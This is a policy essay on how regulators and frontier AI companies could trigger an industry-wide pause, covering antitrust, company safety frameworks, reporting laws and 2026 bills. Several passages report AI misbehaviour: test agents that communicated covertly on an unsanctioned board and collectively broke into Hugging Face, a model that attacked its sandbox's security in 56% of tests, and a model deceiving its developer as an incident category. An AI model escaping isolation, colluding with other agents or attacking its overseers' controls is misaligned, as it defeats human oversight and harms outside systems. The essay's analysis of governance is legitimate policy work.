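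One existing route is section 708 of the Defense Production Act. It lets the President consult industry and approve voluntary agreements that "help provide for the national defense". Companies that carry out such an agreement receive a defence against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. If a model were found to be capable of helping to make a biological weapon, an agreement to pause might plausibly qualify, and it would need no new statute.

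Such an agreement would still be voluntary, however. A developer could refuse to join, and the others would again be pausing while a rival continued. The agreement would also depend on a willing President. Fortune reports that Trump rejected the calls for regulation and has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

New guidance from the competition authorities would be easier to obtain. In 2000 the Department of Justice and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. The guidelines included "safety zones" for arrangements that were very unlikely to harm competition. One covered collaborations with no more than 20% of a market, and another covered joint research when at least three independent research efforts could take its place. Neither would fit an industry-wide pause, which would leave no independent effort at the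 frontier. Restoring the old guidelines would therefore not be enough. The authorities would also have to explain when they would apply the rule of reason to a pause.

The two authorities asked for public comments on new guidelines in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to create clear safe harbours for cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said replacing the old guidelines was "key to promoting certainty", according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The authorities were still working on the guidelines in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel in *The Prompt* (2026) what the new version should address.

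Developers don't have to wait for the guidelines. A company can describe its plan to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter. The department may reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. According to ProMarket, it handled such requests quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic and let medical suppliers work together on protective equipment and medicines. But the suppliers were cooperating to increase output, while developers would be asking for permission to reduce it.

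A favourable letter states only the department's present intentions. It makes a later federal case much less likely, but neither a letter nor general guidance binds private plaintiffs or the states, so the subscribers in the earlier example could still claim their $2.25 billion. Felstead suggests that developers may not have asked for a letter because a refusal to answer would leave them more worried.

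An exemption passed by Congress could protect companies from private suits as well. Felstead proposes amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss for ventures that notify the authorities. In the example, that limit would reduce damages from $2.25 billion to $750 million. The Act does not currently protect agreements that restrict the marketing or provision of a product, so a pause would probably fall outside it. Felstead would add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to specific safety triggers, last for a limited time and remain open to review. A court would then consider the developers' reasons for pausing, but they might still lose because the engineers' case would remain an obstacle under the rule of reason.

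The companies have asked for more than this. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that they want to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questions the sincerity of companies that request safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

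The suspicion is reasonable because a pause can also protect the leading companies' market position. A member of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel said that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Most of the panel opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. The companies disagree about how much they need an exemption. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety, while Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

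An exemption for sharing information has better prospects because it would limit competition law much less. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute drafted a similar rule for AI in 2025, covering "information or assistance" that companies provide to prevent, investigate or mitigate a frontier model risk. In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which concerns sharing information about such risks. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) argues that a proposed bill would help keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security.

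An exemption on the Law Reform Institute's model would probably protect the warning but not an agreement to stop. The company in the virology example could tell its two rivals what its model had done, and each would then have to decide for itself whether to pause. That might be sufficient if both rivals feared the capability enough to stop once they knew of it. But a rival that cared more about getting ahead would learn from the warning that the leader was about to slow down.

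## What company policies promise to report, and what happened when thresholds were crossed

Apart from some statutory duties, a developer's own safety framework determines whether anyone outside the company learns of a threshold finding. A regulatory trigger requires prompt notice to a regulator, but the largest developers promise little such notice in their frameworks. Some frameworks also let a company relax its safeguards when a rival behaves badly.

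### Who would hear of a finding

The table compares the promises in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), and a clause that Google DeepMind (2025) announced with an earlier version of its framework.

| Developer | Audience | Finding | Deadline | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The public | An internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research "significantly exceed" those already analysed, or a significantly more capable public release | 30 days for the internal model | Anthropic judges whether the risk qualifies and what to redact |
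| OpenAI | The public | Test results for "major deployments", with details of safeguards for models beyond High | None | OpenAI may redact or summarise |
| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate government authorities" | A critical capability level that poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety | None | DeepMind only "aims" to share, and only where sharing helps the development of safe AI |

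Anthropic's policy, now in version 3.4, is the most detailed. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report may describe the state of its models up to 30 days earlier. Between reports, the 30-day rule covers internal models, but only for two dangers: sabotage by misaligned AI, and AI that takes over the work of AI researchers. If the company in the virology example followed this policy and kept its model in-house, it would not have to publish anything because of the biological result alone. A model that good at virology might well be good at AI research too, and the rule could cover it for that reason. Anthropic does plan to share the most worrying routes to novel biological and chemical weapons with policymakers. A government would then know what to watch for, but not necessarily that a particular model could already do it.

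Anthropic's previous policy, version 2.2 of May 2025, came closer to what a trigger needs. In it, Anthropic promised to "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than its default safeguards, known as ASL-2. A footnote added that if Anthropic continued training such a model without releasing it to the public, it would probably share the evaluation details with the government instead of publishing them. Anthropic named no agency and set no deadline, but the promise did cover a dangerous model that nobody outside the company had seen. The current version does not contain this promise. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, when it also dropped its unilateral commitment to pause.

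Readers now get a fuller account of the risks than they did under the old policy, though possibly months after the finding. Outside reviewers may see it somewhat sooner, because when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version, at least one reviewer must receive a nearly complete copy within a week of the board receiving it. Anthropic then asks for public comments within 30 days. This timetable would be too slow for a regulator to rely on if rivals were three weeks behind.

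OpenAI ties disclosure to deployment, so it may publish no report on a model that stays inside the company. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The passage on external reporting covers incidents, which OpenAI investigates and, if the law requires it, reports by the legal deadline. The passage also allows other outreach where OpenAI considers it advisable.

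DeepMind's clause is the only one in the table that mentions governments, and it has the most qualifications. A developer that has locked away a dangerous model could conclude that the risk is no longer "unmitigated" and that it has nothing to share, even if its rivals are about to build the same thing. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has since reached version 3.1, and ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, lists the promise in much the same words. A critique, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the new version still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

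Meta and xAI made commitments that were less useful to a regulator, at least in the clauses that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quoted in December 2025. Meta promised to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk, but that clause did not name anyone outside Meta whom the company would notify. xAI said only that it "may utilize" the thresholds and procedures it described. Its policy had conditions for halting deployment but, unlike Meta's, none for halting development.

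### Clauses about rivals

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy also covered the case where another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because it would then add little to the danger. If it lowered them, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate.

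OpenAI has a similar clause, with stricter conditions. It must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own requirements if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, if it publicly admits the change, and if its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. The clause contains no promise to press for regulation. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause when OpenAI published the framework.

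Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and a rival releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards rated 4. OpenAI could then drop to 5 and still meet the condition that it stay ahead of the rival. It is harder to say whether OpenAI could also show that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased, but that argument gets easier the more dangerous the rival's model already is. The least careful company therefore helps to set the standard for the others. Under a regulatory trigger, OpenAI would instead have to hold back because of the rival's model, and the regulator would stop the rival as well.

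If a developer finds a danger and behaves well, as when the virology company reports its result and withholds the model, the clauses neither allow rivals to relax nor require them to be more careful. The promise to lobby for regulation is the only part that, like a trigger, works toward restricting other developers, but it restricts nobody until a government acts.

Anthropic's current policy replaces the old footnote with commitments that depend on its competitors' progress and safeguards. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar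 cost, it will make a "significant effort" to match it, though not necessarily by delaying.

That leaves out a competitor that is close behind and careless, the main case a trigger is for. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the commitments do not cover, but does not promise to. The two promises to delay also apply only to what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models, so a biological finding would not activate either one. Anthropic's models qualify only if they can replace its entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research.

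If Anthropic believes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and proceeds partly because others would pose the risk anyway, it must publish its reasoning and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If that reason plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must approve the report. These requirements make it harder for Anthropic to loosen safeguards quietly, but they still let it proceed.

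Researchers at GovAI, the centre behind *Coordinated Pausing*, have mixed feelings about the rewrite. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they prefer honesty about a company's constraints to promises it would not keep, but worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they are right, developers may be more likely to copy a company when it loosens its commitments than when it acts cautiously.

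### Two precautionary findings in 2025

Anthropic first activated its stronger ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so. Version 2.2 of its policy required Anthropic to "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold if it could not show that the model was safely below it.

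The ASL-3 safeguards include automated filters (classifiers) that block dangerous exchanges, controls on trusted users' access, and protection against theft of the weights. They restricted how customers could use the model but did not stop Anthropic from selling it. The policy would have stopped the training of equally capable models only if the security measures had not been ready. Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed those measures so that they no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the particular threat at issue required many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through users defeating the filters than through theft. The reasoning may be sound, but a regulator would not want a company to be able to revise the standard a week before its own finding brought it into force.

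The public learned of the decision on the day of release. Anthropic's promise to notify the US government also applied, but it had no deadline, so Anthropic could have kept it without giving officials time to act before the release. No rule required other developers to test for the same capability or add safeguards.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion eight weeks later. On 17 July 2025 it launched ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. It launched the system with the safeguards its framework required at that level. OpenAI has since said that it takes this precaution when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold.

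The two decisions came close together, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic's finding influenced OpenAI. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had set out its preparations in June 2025 because its own models were approaching the threshold. Two developers with similar technology and similar thresholds would probably reach them at about the same time. A developer with weaker tests would have been free to ignore the news from both.

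Both companies had prepared safeguards in advance and could release their products at once, so neither case resembles a pause. A trigger that stopped every developer as soon as one company could not rule out a danger would have imposed a much heavier burden than either company accepted for itself. A regulator might reasonably respond to findings like these by requiring the same safeguards from every developer and reserving a pause for dangers that existing safeguards can't contain.

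### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including major operating systems and browsers. It withheld the model from general release and, under an arrangement called Project Glasswing, gave access to selected companies and organisations that maintain important software so that they could repair the flaws first. It also said it was discussing the model's cyber capabilities with US officials.

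This restriction was much tighter than the one on Claude Opus 4, but no threshold in Anthropic's policy required it. The policy lists four thresholds: known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None covers cyberattacks, although OpenAI has thresholds for them. A trigger that relied on each company's own thresholds could therefore have missed one of the most important discoveries of the year.

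Anthropic's restraint did not stop its rivals from working towards the same capability. OpenAI had treated one of its models as High in cybersecurity since February, and by August, four months after Anthropic's announcement, it had a stronger one that it thought might be Critical. By itself, Anthropic's decision gave software maintainers roughly those few months to make repairs, which may have been very valuable, but it did not delay similar models elsewhere.

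### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra, the stronger model, is the clearest example so far of a developer responding to a threshold finding. On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

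OpenAI announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring every use in which the model could act on its own, and said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing. Nothing in the transparency section of its framework required it to disclose this so quickly. Companies can therefore voluntarily report faster than their written promises suggest. However, OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny because its agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks before, and a company under less public scrutiny might have waited.

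By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to confirm the finding. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two unreported flaws. Working with experts, it also produced an attack that took control of a computer's command line when the browser opened a web page.

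OpenAI restarted its largest postponed training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. A regulator that waited for OpenAI to announce a confirmed finding would have ordered rivals to stop after OpenAI had already resumed. A regulator that acted on the first warning could have acted almost four weeks earlier, but with a greater risk of ordering a needless pause.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security standards, and OpenAI bore these alone. Monitoring by itself uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. A rival with a similar model but no such monitoring could use that computing power for research or customers. A full pause creates a larger disadvantage of the same kind.

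The safeguards also show why a regulator would need its own standard for ending a pause. In tests with prompts designed to get around the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's framework lets the company decide for itself whether this is good enough for release, and it judged that it was when combined with monitoring and limits on who may use the advanced cyber features. Another developer or a government might not accept a model that complied with about one in twelve forbidden requests in these tests.

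OpenAI's framework had not kept up with the technology either. In April 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August, eleven days after the first Astra announcement, that OpenAI was still rewriting it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that in late September the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices. OpenAI had not committed to updating the document by then, only said it expected to, and it did add safeguards before it had rewritten the rules. But a regulator planning to enforce the company's own policy would have found little in it about what to require at the Critical level.

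### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began with a test of OpenAI's models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Astra was not involved. Because this was an incident, OpenAI had to respond whether or not any model had crossed a threshold.

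OpenAI responded more strongly to the break-in, in some respects, than to the Astra finding. It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more secure way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. OpenAI attributes the slower pace of that summer to the incident and the Astra finding together, so the exact contribution of each is unknown.

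OpenAI later built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which a model could either solve the task or attack the security systems around it. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. The agents were dangerous partly because they ran inside the company, where OpenAI did not monitor every model that used tools. An industry-wide pause on public releases alone would not have restricted this kind of internal work.

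Some consequences reached other developers. Axios reported that OpenAI and other frontier companies faced more scrutiny after models escaped from their test environments. OpenAI shared some of what it had learned, which other companies could use to secure their own research. The September accord at the White House covered six companies but was not binding. California sued only OpenAI over the break-in in November.

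Anthropic's six-week delay is the strongest sign that the incident affected a rival's conduct, because the break-in helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down. A voluntary response can therefore spread from one company to another. But this one took more than four months to come, Anthropic chose its length and scope, and the break-in was only part of the reason. This one case doesn't show whether a rival would respond to a finding that had caused no visible harm.

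The threshold findings had less effect on other developers. After each one, the developer restricted its own model, and others adopted comparable measures, if at all, when their own models reached a similar level. Developers may have copied one another privately. Staged access to cyber capabilities at both Anthropic and OpenAI may be an example, or both companies may have seen the same problem and chosen the obvious solution. Neither explanation involves a company halting work on a model because a competitor had found a danger in a different one, which an industry-wide pause would require.

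Anthropic draws a similar conclusion in its own policy. It considers its industry-wide recommendations too demanding to follow unconditionally when other developers don't. It thinks the best way to implement them is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers, decide which must provide a risk analysis, and judge whether the analysis is adequate. This oversight would give a regulator much of the information it needs to act on a finding, but someone would still need the legal power to stop the other companies.

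## What laws and bills require, and what a report can set off

A law could trigger an industry-wide pause only if it required developers to report a threshold finding before anyone was harmed, and let the regulator restrict other developers because of that report. California, New York and the European Union set deadlines for reporting incidents. California and the EU also collect some threshold findings, though often too late to help. None of the three lets a regulator stop one company's work because another company has found a danger. The main federal bills of 2026 would not allow this either, based on the terms known so far.

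### Incident reports in California and New York

Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for developers' staff, give these deadlines for reporting incidents.

| Law | Event | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
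| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incident | The state | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | European AI Office | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | European AI Office | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death | European AI Office | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | European AI Office | 15 days |

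New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires more detailed safety frameworks than California's law but is otherwise similar. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said the maximum penalties were $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident: a death or injury caused by a developer losing control of a model, a catastrophic risk that materialises, a death or injury after unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. Only the last can happen without anyone being harmed, and it doesn't count if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it. The company in the virology example would therefore have no incident to report, because its model hasn't harmed or deceived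 anyone.

Another part of SB 53 comes closer to what a trigger needs. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. A threshold finding could therefore reach the state before the developer released the model. But the duty concerns internal use, so the virology company might leave out its result, reasoning that it matters only if outsiders get hold of the model.

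The summary could also come too late. Suppose the finding is equally likely to fall on any day of a 13-week quarter and the rivals are three weeks behind. The state then learns of the finding before the rivals catch up only if it falls in the last three weeks of the quarter. If it falls in the first ten weeks, which has about a 77% chance, the rivals catch up first.

SB 53 also lets California fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own safety framework. If Anthropic had put its old promise to notify the US government into the framework it publishes under SB 53, the state could fine the company for breaking that promise. But companies write these frameworks themselves, so they can avoid such an obligation by leaving the promise out.

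An employee may be able to tell the authorities sooner than the company has to. SB 53 protects California-based staff who assess or manage risk when they report to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority, if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. They don't have to wait for an incident, so one of the virology company's risk staff could report the result on the day it came in. A regulator could hardly rely on this, because it depends on one person's willingness to report without the company's approval.

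SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from California's public records law. Officials may share incident reports and employees' reports with the Governor, the Legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but the statute doesn't provide for warning other developers. It also doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services power to halt training or block a release, so a report can at most lead someone else in government to act.

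### The European Union

The EU has stronger powers. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and its code of practice explains how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has to show by other adequate means that it complies. According to the Commission's guidelines, such companies may face more requests for information.

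Article 52 of the Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model meets the criterion for systemic risk. The criterion is the amount of computation, which a developer can meet before it has tested the model for anything, so this is not a duty to report a threshold finding.

The Commission learns about dangerous capabilities mainly from the model reports that signatories send to its AI Office. Each report contains evaluation results and the developer's reasons for considering the risk acceptable, and it is due by the time the model goes on the market. The Commission would therefore learn of a worrying result if the developer still planned to sell the model, but a developer that withheld its model could argue that it had nothing to send. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models "used for research, development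 or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. The argument might fail, since the code has signatories assess risks throughout a model's life, but settling it could take up the weeks in which the Commission would need to act.

The code is more useful after an incident. The developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports include the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective measures. A regulator investigating a threshold finding would want much the same information.

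The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 it can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine for a developer is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, which limits what they could tell the developer's rivals.

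Under these powers, the Commission may evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, so after the virology company's report it could ask the two rivals whether their models had the same capability, and then test them. But it would need evidence about each rival's own model before restricting that model. Its restrictions also apply to the European market, so a rival could keep training in the meantime. Investigating each company separately is slower than ordering them all to stop at once.

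### Bills that would give the US government earlier access

Several federal bills would let officials examine a model before its release, so they could find a danger without relying on the developer to report it. Congress had passed none of them by early December, and any still pending when its term ends in January will lapse.

Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act in July. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to frontier models at least 21 days before putting them on the market, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. Under Executive Order 14409, developers currently may voluntarily offer a model for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. Warner's bill wouldn't require the government's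 approval or oblige developers to fix what the agency found. It would also leave incident reporting voluntary, according to Curi's *Inside Sen. Mark Warner’s AI plan* (2026).

Even if the agency's own tests found that a model had crossed a threshold, this bill wouldn't let it stop that model, let alone a competitor's. The agency might still persuade the developer to wait. But it would see only models that companies planned to release, so it would never see the virology company's model.

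Warner has also proposed defining frontier models by their capabilities. A bill text that the U.S. Senate (2026) published in July defines a frontier model as one that shows, or could be modified to show, high performance "at tasks that pose a serious risk" to national security, economic security or public health. This definition suits a trigger better than a computation threshold does, because a dangerous result would itself bring the model under the law. However, someone has to test a model before anyone can know whether the law applies to it. The bill would also give the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an AI risk board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency.

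Warner tried again in September with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would create an AI safety board and require access to models 45 days before release. In *Warner says AI safety can't wait*, Belmore (2026) described it as a bill for safety testing before new models come out. Officials would have more than twice as long to check a finding as they would with 21 days, but the 45 days are still counted back from a planned release.

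On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. One objection is enough to defeat such a request (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The failure is therefore little evidence of how many senators would vote for the bill. Warner has promised to keep pressing for it.

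### Bills that would let the government stop a model

Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy advanced AI unless they took part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Tech Jack Solutions lists the bill as active in the current Congress. Because the government would run the programme, a developer could not avoid a finding by declining to test. But the ban on deployment depends on whether a developer takes part, not on what the programme finds at another company.

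The Senate leadership's draft would go further by letting the government block the release of certain unsafe models, though developers could challenge the decision in federal court. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, has been negotiating the draft with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan reported in mid-September that the negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. The draft would also override state AI laws. If it replaced SB 53 without its own reporting duty, the federal government could gain the power to block models but have less information for deciding when to use it.

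The draft would also impose a duty of care, requiring companies to try to prevent catastrophic risks when they design their products. This might let one developer's finding affect another indirectly. Suppose the virology company published a warning and a rival released a similar model without checking it. If someone then used the rival's model to cause harm, the rival would have trouble arguing in court that it could not have foreseen the danger. But this would apply only if the rival had known of the warning, and a court would usually consider it only after the harm. The threat of liability might make the rival more careful, but it could legally keep training.

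The negotiations stalled soon afterwards. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* on 29 September that the Commerce Committee would not act before the midterm elections. Cruz said any markup, where a committee amends and votes on a bill, would have to wait for the weeks between the election and the new Congress. According to Parekh, Senate Democrats are now preparing comprehensive AI legislation for 2027, when their party will control both houses. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

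Barrett reported that Bernie Sanders' bill to ban superintelligence would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. The department could in principle operate a trigger for an industry-wide pause over dangers that arise below superintelligence.

### Anthropic's proposals and Amodei's five principles

Anthropic has moved towards supporting stronger government powers over the year. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the government have the power to block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Developers would publish summaries of their tests and regular risk reports, and at least one independent evaluator would publish a review of both. The government could learn of a threshold finding from these documents,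 but the blocking power would cover deployment, which in the ordinary sense does not include training or internal use.

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). This would be a poor basis for an industry-wide trigger, because a rival that had not yet built the dangerous capability could reply that the risk from its own model was not imminent. Anthropic said it would rewrite a passage overriding some state laws.

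In his essay of 30 November, Amodei asks for more than was in the June framework. He names five principles for legislation, and Parekh summarises what each would require of companies at or near the frontier.

1. Risk assessment. A developer assesses every frontier model when it begins training it or using it internally, and discloses serious incidents. It shares the sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators.
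2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or third parties they license, test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government can block a release or an internal training run.
3. Embedded evaluators. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, much as bank examiners do, and check that its safety practices work as described.
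4. A speed limit. A developer waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Pacing the frontier. A qualified agency blocks the training or deployment of models that reach capability thresholds without matching safety and security.

If evaluators were embedded at the virology company, its result would probably reach someone outside quickly, even without a formal notice. The second principle would let the government act on that result while the model was still in-house. Neither the EU's market powers nor the Senate draft clearly allows this. Parekh compares the second and fifth principles together to a licence to train, because they would let the government stop a training run even without an imminent risk. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to keep such decisions from being arbitrary or secretive.

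Each block would still apply to only one model. But with evaluators inside every company, a rival could hardly cross a threshold unnoticed, so the blocks would protect almost as well as a trigger for an industry-wide pause.

In September Amodei considered an alternative to thresholds, a cap on the computing power that developers may spend on making models more capable. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. The same reasoning applies to a trigger, under which a developer could earn an early release by fixing the problem.

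Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees, and would let federal law override state rules only in very narrow areas. Under such a law, a state could add its own trigger even if Congress did not.

### Why a waiting period needs no finding

The 60-to-90-day wait is the only part of Amodei's plan that would slow every frontier developer regardless of test results. It begins when a developer has trained a significantly more capable model. Nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous, report it or persuade a regulator to act, so a company can't avoid the wait by running weak tests.

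A waiting period that applies to every company also preserves a company's lead. Suppose company A finishes a model on 1 January and company B finishes a similar one 42 days later, on 12 February. If both must wait 60 days before using their models for research, A can start on 2 March and B on 13 April, so A is still 42 days ahead. If only A waited, B could start on 12 February, 18 days before A.

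The drawback is that the length of the wait doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is. The virology company would wait just as long with a harmless model as with one that helped design a pathogen, and it could then use either to develop the next generation, even if no one had found an adequate safeguard. The wait also restricts only one use of the model. Under Anthropic's 14-day version, safety and security teams can use a new model immediately. A law would also have to define "significantly more capable", or a developer could release many small improvements and never wait.

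The speed limit is therefore better suited than a trigger to the general danger that AI will improve itself faster than people can follow, while a trigger works better against a specific danger. The two could be used together, since a compulsory wait after each new model would give a regulator up to 90 days to confirm a finding, although other training and research would continue.

Amodei does not regard any of this as a general pause. He rejects one because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to think otherwise, he writes, it would stop. The first reason counts against any long halt that foreign developers ignore, including one that a trigger imposes. But under his fifth principle, the agency would have to stop every frontier model if they all reached a threshold before anyone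 had adequate safeguards. He objects to stopping without a condition that developers can meet.

On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called in an essay for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would raise these limits only as they proved their safeguards. Parekh points out that the essay includes no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. A developer that exceeded the limits would face only its competitors' disapproval.

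### The White House accord

The accord that Trump signed with six companies on 29 September keeps reporting inside each company. The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's four layers of controls. First, a company monitors "the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team then checks that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

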